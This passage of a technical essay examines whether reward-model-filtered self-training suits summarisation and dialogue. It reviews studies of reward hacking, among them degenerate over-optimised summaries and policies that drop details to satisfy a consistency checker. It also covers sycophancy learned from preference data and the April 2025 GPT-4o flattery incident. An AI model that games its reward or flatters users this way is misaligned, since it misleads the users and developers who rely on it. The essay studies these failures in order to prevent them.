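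These are large gains for a small amount of extra compute, but R2M takes its labels from the scores it is supposed to correct. If a bad answer gets the top score, it becomes the preferred answer in the new pair, and the update tends to raise its score further. The hidden states may carry enough information to counteract some of these errors. A comparison of finished policies can't show whether R2M prevents overoptimisation or just delays it. The method is also designed for online training, where the policy changes at every step. In ReST or RAFT, developers can replace the reward model between rounds.

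### What new labels cost

Self-training guided by a reward model is appealing partly because people label a limited set of comparisons once and computers do the rest. Collecting new comparisons each round reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. Wolf and colleagues used 1,000 per round, which would cover 0.03% of the 6.4 million answers sampled in the example round. At five minutes each, 1,000 comparisons would take a person about 83 hours. The Reddit summary dataset alone already contains 64,000.

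Developers would probably need more real labels than simulated ones. If a quarter of labels are wrong, a true preference of 70% to 30% looks like 60% to 40%. The gap is half as wide, so measuring it with the same precision takes about four times as many comparisons. The cost also grows with the number of tasks and languages, and comparing two long conversations or technical answers can take much more than five minutes. Developers also have to wait for the labels before starting the next round.

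The suggested test before training uses 400 comparisons of each of two kinds, which gives developers 800 labelled pairs of the policy's own answers. They can add these pairs to the training data for the next reward model, but they will then need new pairs to test it.

Synthetic pairs are best for adding ordinary comparisons, where the existing reward model is already fairly reliable. Human comparisons are more useful for the answers that the filter is about to select. Strong disagreement within an ensemble of reward models can help identify some of the doubtful answers. But some of the human comparisons should use randomly chosen top-scoring answers, including those on which all the models agree, because an error they share produces no disagreement.

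## Does summarisation meet the conditions?

Gulcehre and colleagues named summarisation first among the tasks that suit ReST. Summarisation easily meets the sampling condition. The reward condition is harder to meet, because people may like a summary that misstates its source, and they have to read the source carefully to notice the error.

Source texts are plentiful, and self-training doesn't need a human summary of each one. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues collected 287,790 Reddit posts for training, fewer than half of which had a usable summary by the person who posted. They limited summaries to 48 tokens. At that length, 64 samples for each of 100,000 posts come to about 0.3 billion tokens, a tenth of the total in the earlier example of a sampling round. Long sources add to the compute needed, since reading a 100,000-token novel takes roughly as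 much as writing fifty 2,000-token summaries of it.

Good summaries are also common from the start. After ordinary fine-tuning, 20% of the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries received the top overall mark, close to the 23% for summaries that Reddit users wrote.

### Predicting what readers prefer

Stiennon and colleagues took unusual care over their preference data. Before reading the post, labellers wrote down what they understood from each summary, which exposed ambiguous wording. They then read the post and chose the better summary. The dataset has 64,832 comparisons and took thousands of hours of labelling. On one subset, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

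The next table shows how often three predictors matched a labeller's choice between two summaries by the same policy. The reward model is the larger of the two main ones, with 6.7 billion parameters:

| Source of the summaries | Another labeller | Reward model | Choosing the longer summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised policy, Reddit | 70.8% | 69.7% | 56.9% |
| Policy trained on human feedback, Reddit | 60.4% | 62.3% | 55.8% |
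| Supervised policy, news | 66.9% | 66.5% | 62.4% |

In all three rows the reward model did about as well as a single person. The second row matters most for robustness, because it covers the kind of answers that training had made common. The reward model's accuracy fell there, but so did agreement between people, perhaps because the summaries had become closer in quality. The figure for people has a margin of error of several points. The majority view of three labellers did better than one labeller, matching the researchers' choices 77% of the time compared with 72%.

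Although the reward model had learned only from Reddit comparisons, it predicted choices between news summaries almost as well as a person could. This is limited evidence of transfer, because always choosing the longer summary did nearly as well. The policy's news summaries are better evidence. They averaged 5.25 out of 7, against 5.40 for those of a model fine-tuned on news, even though the policy's were little more than half as long.

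The researchers also tested how sensitive the reward models were to detail. Labellers improved existing summaries with minimal edits, and other people preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time. The larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a smaller one, with 1.3 billion parameters, did so 79.4% of the time. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger model scored the original higher in 97.2% of cases.

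However, both models had odd weaknesses. The larger one preferred a post's title written twice to the same title written once 42% of the time. For posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, the smaller one usually preferred a summary with "What should I do?" added at the end, though the posters weren't asking for advice. About two thirds of the training posts were about relationships, where such a question is natural.

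### What over-optimised summaries looked like

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimise against a reward model by training several policies against an earlier version of their smaller reward model, with progressively weaker KL penalties. Labellers compared the policies' summaries with the Reddit users' own. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, labellers liked them less while the predicted preference kept rising, and eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with human preferences.

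The published samples come from a policy about 250 nats from its starting point. For a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics, the summary described a "dude" who stubbornly put off his hobby, listed the harm to his fitness, and ended with swearing and a plea for change. Summaries about a broken fridge and a roommate's rent followed almost the same template, with invented spellings, triple question marks and often a closing "pls halp". They still conveyed the gist of the post. The pleas seem to exaggerate the appeals for advice in the training posts, though the researchers didn't trace the cause.

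These summaries are strange enough that anyone who read a few would stop the training. A short run of self-training is unlikely to produce anything like them, because one round of best-of-64 moves a policy only about 3 nats from its starting point. It is more likely to promote faults that look like good writing, such as unnecessary length and plausible false statements.

### Length

The trained policies wrote longer summaries than the supervised ones. To separate length from quality, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a model that used the policy behind each summary and the ratio of their lengths to predict which summary people chose. Setting the ratio to one lowered the larger policy's win rate against the Reddit users' summaries by about 5 points, to about 65%. Length accounted for about a third of its advantage over the supervised policy.

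The reward model favoured longer summaries more than people did. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. For edits that added length, both figures were about 89%.

Length is hard to correct for because it is partly a merit. *DecipherPref* (2023), a study of what drives people's choices between summaries, notes that a longer summary can seem more credible because it is comprehensive, while a short one may omit something critical. Crude corrections can therefore do harm, and *One Bias After Another* (2026) cites evidence that existing ones often overcorrect. That paper aims only to prevent extra words from making a wrong answer score higher than a right one, not to remove every effect of length on the score.

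For summarisation, a simpler solution is to set the length in advance. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), OpenAI researchers asked labellers to judge how well each summary used its length, as if that length had been the limit. Length then had no significant effect on the ratings. In self-training, developers could put a target length in each prompt and rank only the summaries close to it. Length is the easier of the two faults to control because a program can count words exactly.

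### Factual consistency

A summary is factually consistent if its source supports everything it states. Preference comparisons measure this only indirectly, because labellers weigh it against other qualities. The instructions in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* listed accuracy third, after capturing the essence of the post and being clear, and gave more weight to qualities higher on the list.

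One example shows the trade-off between accuracy and coverage. A woman wrote that she was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother, who had left when she was 14. One summary mentioned her trouble with the bridal party but also said she was unsure whether to try on dresses, which she had not said. The other was accurate but covered only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four of seven labellers chose the inaccurate summary. Their choice is defensible under the instructions, but it trains a reward model to score a summary containing a false statement above an accurate one.

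The evidence on whether preference training improves accuracy is mixed. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers rated the trained policies as more accurate than the supervised ones, though the largest gain was in coverage. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) tested three other models that had learned from overall preferences on Reddit summaries. On AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual consistency, these models scored 11.8, 8.1 and 1.2 points lower than versions without that training. Scores on a second automatic measure fell for two of the models and rose for the third.

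Length bias can make this worse, since every added statement is another chance to be wrong. If each statement is correct 95% of the time, independently of the others, a summary with four statements is entirely correct 81% of the time, and one with eight only 66%. For the same reason, a policy rewarded only for consistency can increase its reward by leaving things out.

### Adding a reward for consistency

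Both effects appear in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023). The researchers replaced the preference model with an entailment classifier, which estimates whether one text follows from another. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the article supported the summary, combined with a KL penalty. They trained online on XSum, a set of BBC articles in which the opening sentence serves as the summary. That sentence often contains facts missing from the rest of the article, so models that imitate it learn to make things up.

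Human raters judged summaries of 100 articles, answering "no" for any slight fault. The last two rows are automatic measurements:

| | Supervised | Strong KL penalty | Weak KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article (raters) | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Covers what matters (raters) | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Concise (raters) | 35.0% | 45.3% | 61.0% |
| Supported by the article (classifier) | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
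| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |

The classifier passed 95% of the summaries in the last column, but raters found support for only 57%. From the first column to the last, however, the classifier's figure rose by 31 points and the raters' by 29, so almost all of the improvement was real. A score can therefore be a useful reward even when it is badly wrong about the level of quality.

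The summaries also became less specific. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the classifier's label changed during training. In 27 of them the policy had dropped a detail, such as the reason for an arrest, and in 13 it had chosen a vaguer phrase, such as "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". Raters liked the results, but readers who need the details might not. The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, exploited the reward by writing summaries half as long as the reference summaries. Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles of consistency rewards also led to shorter summaries with fewer numbers.

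The classifier couldn't detect most of the remaining errors. Of 39 summaries that raters found unsupported, 28 added a small detail, typically a name, number or job title. One article mentioned a Kevin O'Malley without giving his job, and the summary called him the Irish ambassador. The classifier accepted most of these additions, so more training against it would not have removed them.

These results come from online training and may not carry over fully to filtering. When the researchers used the same classifier to filter the human-written summaries before ordinary fine-tuning, raters found support for 31.3% of the resulting model's summaries, so any improvement was within the margin of error. They did not test filtering the policy's own samples, which is what ReST would do.

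Combining weak checkers can help. Ye and colleagues scored pairs of similar summaries with two automatic consistency measures, discarded the 27% to 37% of pairs on which the measures disagreed, and trained on the rest with DPO. This raised AlignScore for all four models they tested, whereas training with only one of the measures sometimes lowered it. But a ChatGPT judge preferred summaries from models trained on overall preferences about 60% of the time, apparently because those summaries contained more detail. The study had no human ratings, and AlignScore may share some errors with the measures used for training.

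### How well checkers find unsupported statements

Language models are now better checkers than the classifier of 2023, though estimates of their accuracy vary widely. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tested specialised detectors and general models on four sets of summaries. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on sound summaries and the accuracy on faulty ones, so guessing scores 50%. The best method, a GPT-4o judge, averaged 77.4%. On *FaithBench* (2024), a set of deliberately difficult cases, no method exceeded 68.8%.

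Accuracy on FaithBench rose to 84.0% when the judge, o3-mini, also saw nine other summaries of the same article in which people had marked the errors. In self-training, developers already have many summaries of each source, so people could annotate a few and a judge could check the rest. Annotating summaries for 100,000 articles would be too expensive, but this could work for a smaller set of articles that developers reuse over several rounds.

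Newer judges do better on short news articles, at least by some measures. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the existing human labels on 86% to 89% of summaries in two datasets. In one of those datasets, though, only 18% of summaries were faulty, so calling every summary sound would have matched 82% of the labels. Some of the models' apparent mistakes were errors in the labels. When both models disagreed with a label, human reviewers sided with the models 71% of the time in one dataset and 87% in the other. The reviewers had seen the models' explanations, which may have swayed them.

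Judges also work well when the criteria are narrow. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) describes a test on 522 customer-support cases in which a GPT-4o judge answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the summary covered the customer's issue, recorded what the support agent had promised, and was true to the conversation. The judge matched an expert's answers better than ordinary human annotators did on almost every metric, and worked about 15 times faster. But judges can be unreliable in other fields. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) reports that, on short descriptions of hotels, some judge models consistently marked too many errors and others too few.

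A checker with these error rates is useful as a filter. Suppose that 20% of a policy's summaries contain an unsupported statement. With nine annotated examples, the judge in Tamber and colleagues' test missed 19% of faulty summaries and rejected 13% of sound ones. At those rates, about 5% of the summaries that pass would be faulty. A second pass with the same judge would remove few of these if it always misses the same kinds of error. The faulty share could be higher among the summaries that developers keep. If a preference model ranks the summaries that pass, it will tend to favour more detailed ones, which have more room for errors that the judge missed.

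### Long documents

Checking becomes harder for both models and people as the source gets longer. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested detectors on answers that a model had written from retrieved documents. All the detectors did much worse when the source was longer than 5,000 characters, or about two pages. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of errors found with the share of alarms that were correct, fell by 0.09 to 0.23.

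The time people spend reading sources grows faster than the length of the summary. At 250 words a minute, a 400-word post takes under two minutes to read, while a 75,000-word novel takes about five hours. The suggested test before training uses 400 comparisons of each kind, so reading 400 novels for it would take about 2,000 hours. Making several comparisons per novel would reduce the reading time, but the test would cover fewer sources.

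*LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark for detecting errors in summaries of texts of up to 100,000 tokens, illustrates this difficulty. Sixteen annotators wrote and revised summaries of separate chapters. Language models then produced the faulty summaries, some by inserting errors into the human ones, and supplied most of the labels. Two people validated 204 of the 600 test summaries. They agreed closely, but they could compare a faulty summary with a sound one, which is much easier than finding an error in a summary on its own.

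Preferences may also be a worse guide to long summaries. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on material such as very long texts, groups of related articles and EU legislation in 24 languages. Human raters ranked the human summary higher in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. They also scored each quality separately, and found the human summaries more informative and more faithful but those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 more coherent. Liu and colleagues argue that people who give only an overall preference can mistake fluency for content. Most reward models learn from overall preferences of this kind.

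Developers can make the task smaller by having the model summarise a book in sections and then summarise the summaries, as the OpenAI researchers did in 2021. Each comparison then involves a text short enough for a person to read. That person can still miss errors, since a summary of one chapter may misrepresent an event that only a later chapter explains.

### Which summaries qualify

Short summaries of everyday texts, such as news articles and forum posts, qualify for a round or two of self-training if developers add a consistency check. The check should be a pass-or-fail test before the preference ranking. If developers added the two scores together, a well-written summary could score highly despite a false statement. They should also rank only summaries of similar length, or the policy will learn to write longer ones. People then need to read a sample of the summaries that remain after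 both steps and mark unsupported statements, because training would reinforce those errors.

Workplace summaries with a fixed purpose, like the customer-support notes, meet the conditions even better. A short list of questions covers most of what makes them good, including the details they must contain, so a policy can't pass by leaving everything out.

Explanations of technical work for a general audience need to be checked against more than the source, because good writers add background that the source doesn't contain. A checker given only the source will count that background as an error. In Liu and colleagues' tests, human-written science news scored below the models' average when the checker used only the source, but not when it could also use outside knowledge.

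Summarising books, long reports and large collections of documents doesn't yet meet the conditions if the reward comes from a preference model alone. Readers rarely check these summaries against the whole source, so their preferences are a poor measure of accuracy, and automatic checkers are weakest on such summaries. Medical summaries also lack an agreed standard for what makes one acceptable, as Liu and colleagues note. For these kinds of summary, developers would have to train on sections short enough for people to check, and pay experts to check the finished summaries.

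## Does dialogue meet the conditions?

Dialogue was the second task that Gulcehre and colleagues named as suitable for ReST. Single replies are as easy to sample as summaries. Developers can take a stored conversation, end it after any user message, and have the policy write the next reply 64 times. Sampling becomes harder only when training covers whole conversations, because then something has to write the user's messages.

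The reward condition is the main difficulty. A person can check a summary against its source, but has no source to check advice against. Users also disagree about what a good reply looks like, and the harm from a reply may not appear until several turns later.

### Judging a reply with nothing to check it against

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected preferences for an early assistant. Crowdworkers chatted with it about anything they liked, saw two replies at each turn, and chose the more helpful one. Anthropic told them in the instructions that lying isn't helpful, but they often preferred replies with false web links that didn't work, which they could have discovered with one click.

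Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons, while Stiennon and colleagues' labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of Reddit summaries. The choice of workers may explain part of the difference, since Bai and colleagues selected theirs for good writing and did not screen them for agreement.

The reward model trained on these choices picked the better answer 86% of the time on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, compared with an average of 75% for people. But in its few most confident mistakes, it scored a polished, misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance. In the worst case, a user asked how US presidential elections work. One reply admitted not knowing and suggested a web search. The reward model gave a much higher score to the other, a fluent explanation that put the number of electors at 270 (there are 538).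 Anthropic's researchers had written the misleading reply themselves, so it was unlike the model-written replies in the training data. A filter that made the same mistake during self-training would teach the policy to give misleading answers instead of admitting ignorance.

The reward model was slightly more accurate on the first reply of a conversation than on later ones, and its accuracy was about the same across all later replies. But that accuracy only measures how well the model predicts which reply a person will pick, and the person may pick one that makes the rest of the conversation worse.

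### When the better reply leads to a worse conversation

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that lacks the information it needs to answer well. Asking the user for details may be better than answering at once, but a rater can't tell without seeing the user's reply and how the chatbot uses it.

Suppose that a user asks for a program and leaves out an important detail. A direct answer guesses the detail correctly 60% of the time. Asking first leads to the right program 95% of the time, at a cost of 0.1 for the user's extra effort:

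| Reply | Score for this turn | Value of the whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Ask a question first | 0 | 0.85 |

A filter that scores single turns would discard the question every time, and the policy would learn to guess.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score a reply by simulating what happens next. A second language model plays the user, who has a hidden goal, and the conversation continues for a few turns. The reply's score is then

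value of a reply = average of R, over simulated continuations

R = task success + judge's rating − length penalty

Task success is measured by comparing the final document, program or solution with a reference. A judge model rates how engaging the conversation was. The penalty grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write.

In one test, a simulated user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model immediately wrote code that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested. The trained model first asked about the user's requirements. A judge that rated only the immediate reply scored the code higher, but when the score included two or three simulated turns, the question scored much higher. The question led to a program that passed every test, while the other conversation ended with a faulty program even after the user's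 corrections.

One version of the method is a form of self-training by filtering. It keeps the top-scoring reply at each turn, builds conversations out of them, and fine-tunes the policy on the result. The researchers compared it with other versions, all starting from Llama-3.1-8B:

| | Documents (BLEU) | Programs that pass | Mathematics correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
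| Starting model, instructed to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| Fine-tuned on top-scoring replies | 35.2 | 11.7% | 13.5% |
| Online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

Filtering did barely better than an instruction to ask questions, and in mathematics the gap was only two problems out of 200. Online DPO, which builds new comparisons from the policy's latest replies, improved more than filtering did.

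In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. But it also learned to ask for clarification when none was needed. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%, and on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. At least one participant in the study complained of having to repeat information.

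This kind of scoring needs much more sampling. If developers score 16 candidate replies by simulating three continuations of two turns each, they must generate 96 more replies and 96 user messages.

Scoring only the finished conversation takes less sampling but doesn't distinguish good replies from bad ones. If a filter keeps the best of 16 conversations, the policy trains on every reply in that conversation, including any that annoyed the user. *EIBench* (2026), which covers emotional conversations, describes the same flaw in standard GRPO, which credits every turn with the final outcome. Its simulator tracks how upset the user is and how willing they are to engage, so training can also reward each reply for the change in the user's state that follows it.

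### Who plays the user?

A simulated user is another stand-in for people, and a policy can exploit its errors too. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained the same 3-billion-parameter assistant with different simulated users while keeping the judge models and their criteria the same. One simulator was a language model prompted to act as a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on users' messages from WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. The researchers then had 283 people write texts with pairs of assistants and choose the better reply at each turn:

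| Simulated user in training | Judges' score with that simulator, before and after | Win rate over the starting assistant, with people |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted to act as a user | 68.5 → 88.5 | 50.6% |
| Fine-tuned on real users' messages | 60.9 → 82.5 | 58.1% |

The judges' scores rose by 20 points or more with both the prompted and the fine-tuned simulator, but people noticed no improvement from training with the prompted one. Prompted simulators are cooperative, write tidy messages and almost never end the conversation, whereas real users are vague, leave things out and lose patience. Using a larger model made the fine-tuned simulator more useful for training but did not significantly improve the prompted one.

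*CollabLLM* also used a prompted simulator, yet people preferred the trained model. Its reward included a comparison with a reference solution, which may have kept the training from going wrong, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

Developers can also avoid simulators by training on single replies to real, stored conversations. Suh and colleagues tried this with the same judges. On WildBench, a test built from real users' requests, the assistant did about as well as the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator and better than all those trained with prompted simulators. WildBench suits this method because it also tests single replies to fixed conversations. In simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator did slightly better. Filtering single replies is therefore the better choice for developers without a realistic simulator, although it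 will still undervalue questions.

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that assistants did better, and training took less compute, when the ratings came from the simulated user rather than an external judge. The simulator's realism matters more in this setup, because its errors affect both the conversation and the score.

### What developers have done about it

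Developers still face the problems that Anthropic met with its early assistant. Bai and colleagues collected their comparisons for helpfulness in three stages. The first 44,000 came mainly from a lightly adapted language model, and the next 52,000 from rejection sampling, usually with the best of 16 replies. The last 22,000 came from policies that the team updated about once a week for five weeks. As the replies improved, it became harder to tell which was better. The final reward model correctly ranked 74% of test pairs from the first stage, 70% from the second and 67% from the third.

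A reward model trained only on helpfulness closely predicted how often people would prefer one ordinary reply to another. Its accuracy fell when both replies in a pair had high scores. Good replies are harder to tell apart, their scores are close together, and the training data contained few of them. The weekly updates were meant to address this shortage of good replies. In a controlled experiment, the team trained one policy on first-stage data only and another on an equal mixture of data from all three stages, using the same total number of comparisons for each. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, and later experiments with simulated judges support this result.

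The team also devised a test that needs no new labels. They split the comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against one of them. The two models' scores agreed at first, but later the second model scored the policy lower than the first did. Larger reward models were more robust. Any developer can run this test, but it can't detect errors that both halves of the data share.

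Earlier in the project, many policies had learned to recommend therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Crowdworkers testing for harm had picked the more harmful of two replies, so the data contained examples of what to avoid but few thoughtful answers to sensitive questions. This made it easy for a policy to score well with a stock response.

Meta relied more directly on filtering. According to its 2023 report on Llama 2, it collected new preference labels in weekly batches and trained five successive chat models, most of them with rejection sampling alone. It updated the reward model along the way because the reward model's accuracy could drop quickly on replies from a newer chat model. The third version became worse at writing rhymes after training only on samples from the round before, so Meta began to include the best samples from all earlier rounds. For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta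 typically drew 10 to 30 replies per prompt, kept the one the reward model scored highest, and repeated the process over six rounds with new preference data.

DeepSeek was more cautious and used no neural reward model to train R1-Zero, its experiment in learning to reason through reinforcement learning alone. It wrote that such a model may lead to reward hacking in large-scale training, and that retraining the model takes extra compute and complicates the process. For R1, DeepSeek did use preference-based reward models for general dialogue, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final reinforcement learning stage. Training with them for more steps led to reward hacking.

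Developers still use learned preferences for chat, with similar restraint. The *Rufus-Air* recipe puts them last, and training for Nemotron 3 Nano uses a very large reward model that compares replies directly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with a mixture of reward signals, covering whether replies are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's published rules, and liked by users. Mixing signals makes any one of them harder to exploit, but the effect depends on their weights, as OpenAI found in spring 2025.

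### How preferences come to reward agreement

Sycophancy is the form of reward hacking most typical of dialogue. The person who rates a reply may also hold the opinion under discussion, whereas the person who judges a summary usually didn't write the source.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the cause of sycophancy in Anthropic's public preference data. They used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of replies in terms of 23 features, such as whether one reply was more truthful or more assertive than the other. A statistical model fitted to those features predicted people's choices correctly 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which reply people preferred. More truthful replies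 were also more likely to be preferred.

No single feature changed the chance of a reply being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, but repeated selection can turn a small bias into a large one. If agreeing with the user wins 56% of otherwise equal comparisons, it adds 0.24 points to a reply's Bradley–Terry score. In the idealised process that Ferbach and colleagues analysed, a policy that initially agrees 20% of the time would agree about 45% of the time after five rounds and 74% after ten. When the user is wrong, the reward for truthfulness favours disagreement, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

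The researchers tested this with 266 common misconceptions. The reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the persuasive reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the persuasive reply scored higher 45% of the time. The persuasive replies were the best of 4,096 samples according to a related reward model, so they were unusually likely to score well. Hard optimisation would also produce replies of this kind.

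In another test, a policy prompted to be sycophantic generated 4,096 replies to each misconception. For the hardest misconceptions, about 25% of the chosen replies were sycophantic when a perfect judge did the choosing, compared with about 75% when the Claude 2 reward model did. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, a truthful reply was available but the reward model chose a sycophantic one.

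More optimisation sometimes reduced sycophancy and sometimes increased it. Choosing the best of up to 32 replies from an ordinary policy made it less likely to repeat users' mistakes or to give wrong answers they had suggested. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model repeated users' mistakes more often and gave more biased feedback on their work. Before scoring replies, Sharma and colleagues also tried adding an exchange to the start of the conversation in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The same reward model then chose less sycophantic replies. Developers who filter stored samples could do this without retraining anything.

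Agreement isn't a fault when the user is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a judge model assess both how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They applied it to three sets of human preferences:

| | Preferred reply agrees more | Equal | Preferred reply agrees less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's data (HH-RLHF) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
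| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement was weak overall and often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as for valid factual claims. This counts against the explanation that people just like flattery. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model could learn from such data that agreement in general earns reward. Labels on conversations where the user is right can therefore teach the model to agree when the user is wrong.

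The gap in favour of agreement also varied with the source of the labels. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on replies to their own questions. In Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries to study differences in values, it was −2.3 points, a slight preference for disagreement. The datasets differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of rating one's own conversation.

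### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changes involving memory and fresher data. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably added to the shift because they can favour agreeable replies. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change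 at a time, so how much each change contributed is unknown.

The checks before release failed in different ways:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good, but none used to approve releases tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |

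OpenAI released the update based on the first two. The trial was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the measures OpenAI uses in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had just added to the reward. A policy trained to earn approval will tend to score well on those ratings. Tencent's translation system had a similar advantage in the automatic ranking at WMT25.

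The users who pressed thumbs-up may have been sincere. OpenAI wrote in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A reply that endorses a rash decision can please someone at the time and look much worse a week later. If true quality means people's considered judgement, even an accurate record of their immediate reactions is a poor proxy for it.

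The update used online reinforcement learning, but filtering by the same ratings would have favoured the same replies. Even if the developers had read the selected replies before training on them, they might not have noticed much, because a warm, encouraging reply looks harmless on its own and the pattern appears only across many replies. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems, even when user trials look good.

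### One score for many people

Suppose 60% of users prefer brief replies to a certain question and 40% prefer detailed ones. A Bradley–Terry reward model is perfectly calibrated on this question if it scores the brief reply 0.41 points higher. But a filter that keeps only the top-scoring answer will keep the brief one every time. The trained policy then gives brief replies to everyone, including the 40% who prefer detailed ones. More preference data wouldn't help, because the reward model already represents the average preference correctly.

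*Personalized RewardBench* measures how much a general score misses. It has 2,830 questions on the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user with a known list of things the answer should cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the list and one that avoided it. Human raters gave both answers high marks for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, but on the user's own criteria the first averaged about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5.

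The best reward model, also Gemini 3 Flash, chose the right answer at most 76% of the time in any of the three subject areas. When it could see the user's criteria, it was right 98% to 99% of the time. It may have had an advantage in both tests because it had written the answers. Most of the other reward models scored between 60% and 75%. They did better than guessing because some personal criteria, such as clear and practical advice, are ones most people share.

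The researchers then optimised a very small policy against six of the reward models and scored it on users' criteria. The starting policy averaged 0.14. Choosing the best of 16 answers raised the average to between 0.18 and 0.23 with every reward model. PPO without a KL penalty was much less predictable, raising the average to about 0.33 with two reward models and lowering it to 0.09 or below with two others. One of the two that worked best had been the least accurate of the six on the benchmark. With only six reward models, it is doubtful whether the benchmark can predict results. But the contrast between best-of-16 and PPO is a good argument for mild selection when the reward model's score only partly fits the user's criteria.

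One remedy is to tell the reward model about the user. Adding a raw history of the user's past questions generally made existing reward models less accurate, because their training hadn't included such material. Giving them a list of likely criteria drawn from that history worked better. Personal information can also increase sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models. Developers should therefore give the reward model the user's requirements for the answer, such as length, level and purpose, but not the user's opinions on the question.

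### Which conversations qualify

Dialogue meets the conditions when the user can fully judge a reply by reading it, as with rewriting an email, suggesting names for a shop or adjusting the tone of a letter. In these tasks, the user knows what they want, and little depends on later turns. One or two rounds of filtering single replies, with around 16 samples per prompt, are reasonable if the reward model passes the test on its top-scoring answers. Where tastes differ, the prompts should state the preference so that the policy learns to follow it instead of the majority's taste.

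Replies to factual questions, like summaries, need a separate fact check before they are ranked by preference. Some test prompts should contain a false belief or a bad plan, and the judges should know the right answer. Developers can then compare how often the policy's usual replies and the top-scoring replies endorse the user's mistake. If the top-scoring replies do so more often, training will make the policy more sycophantic, however much people like those replies. Users' ratings are safer for rejecting replies than for selecting them. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, whereas a thumbs-up may only mean the reply was pleasant.

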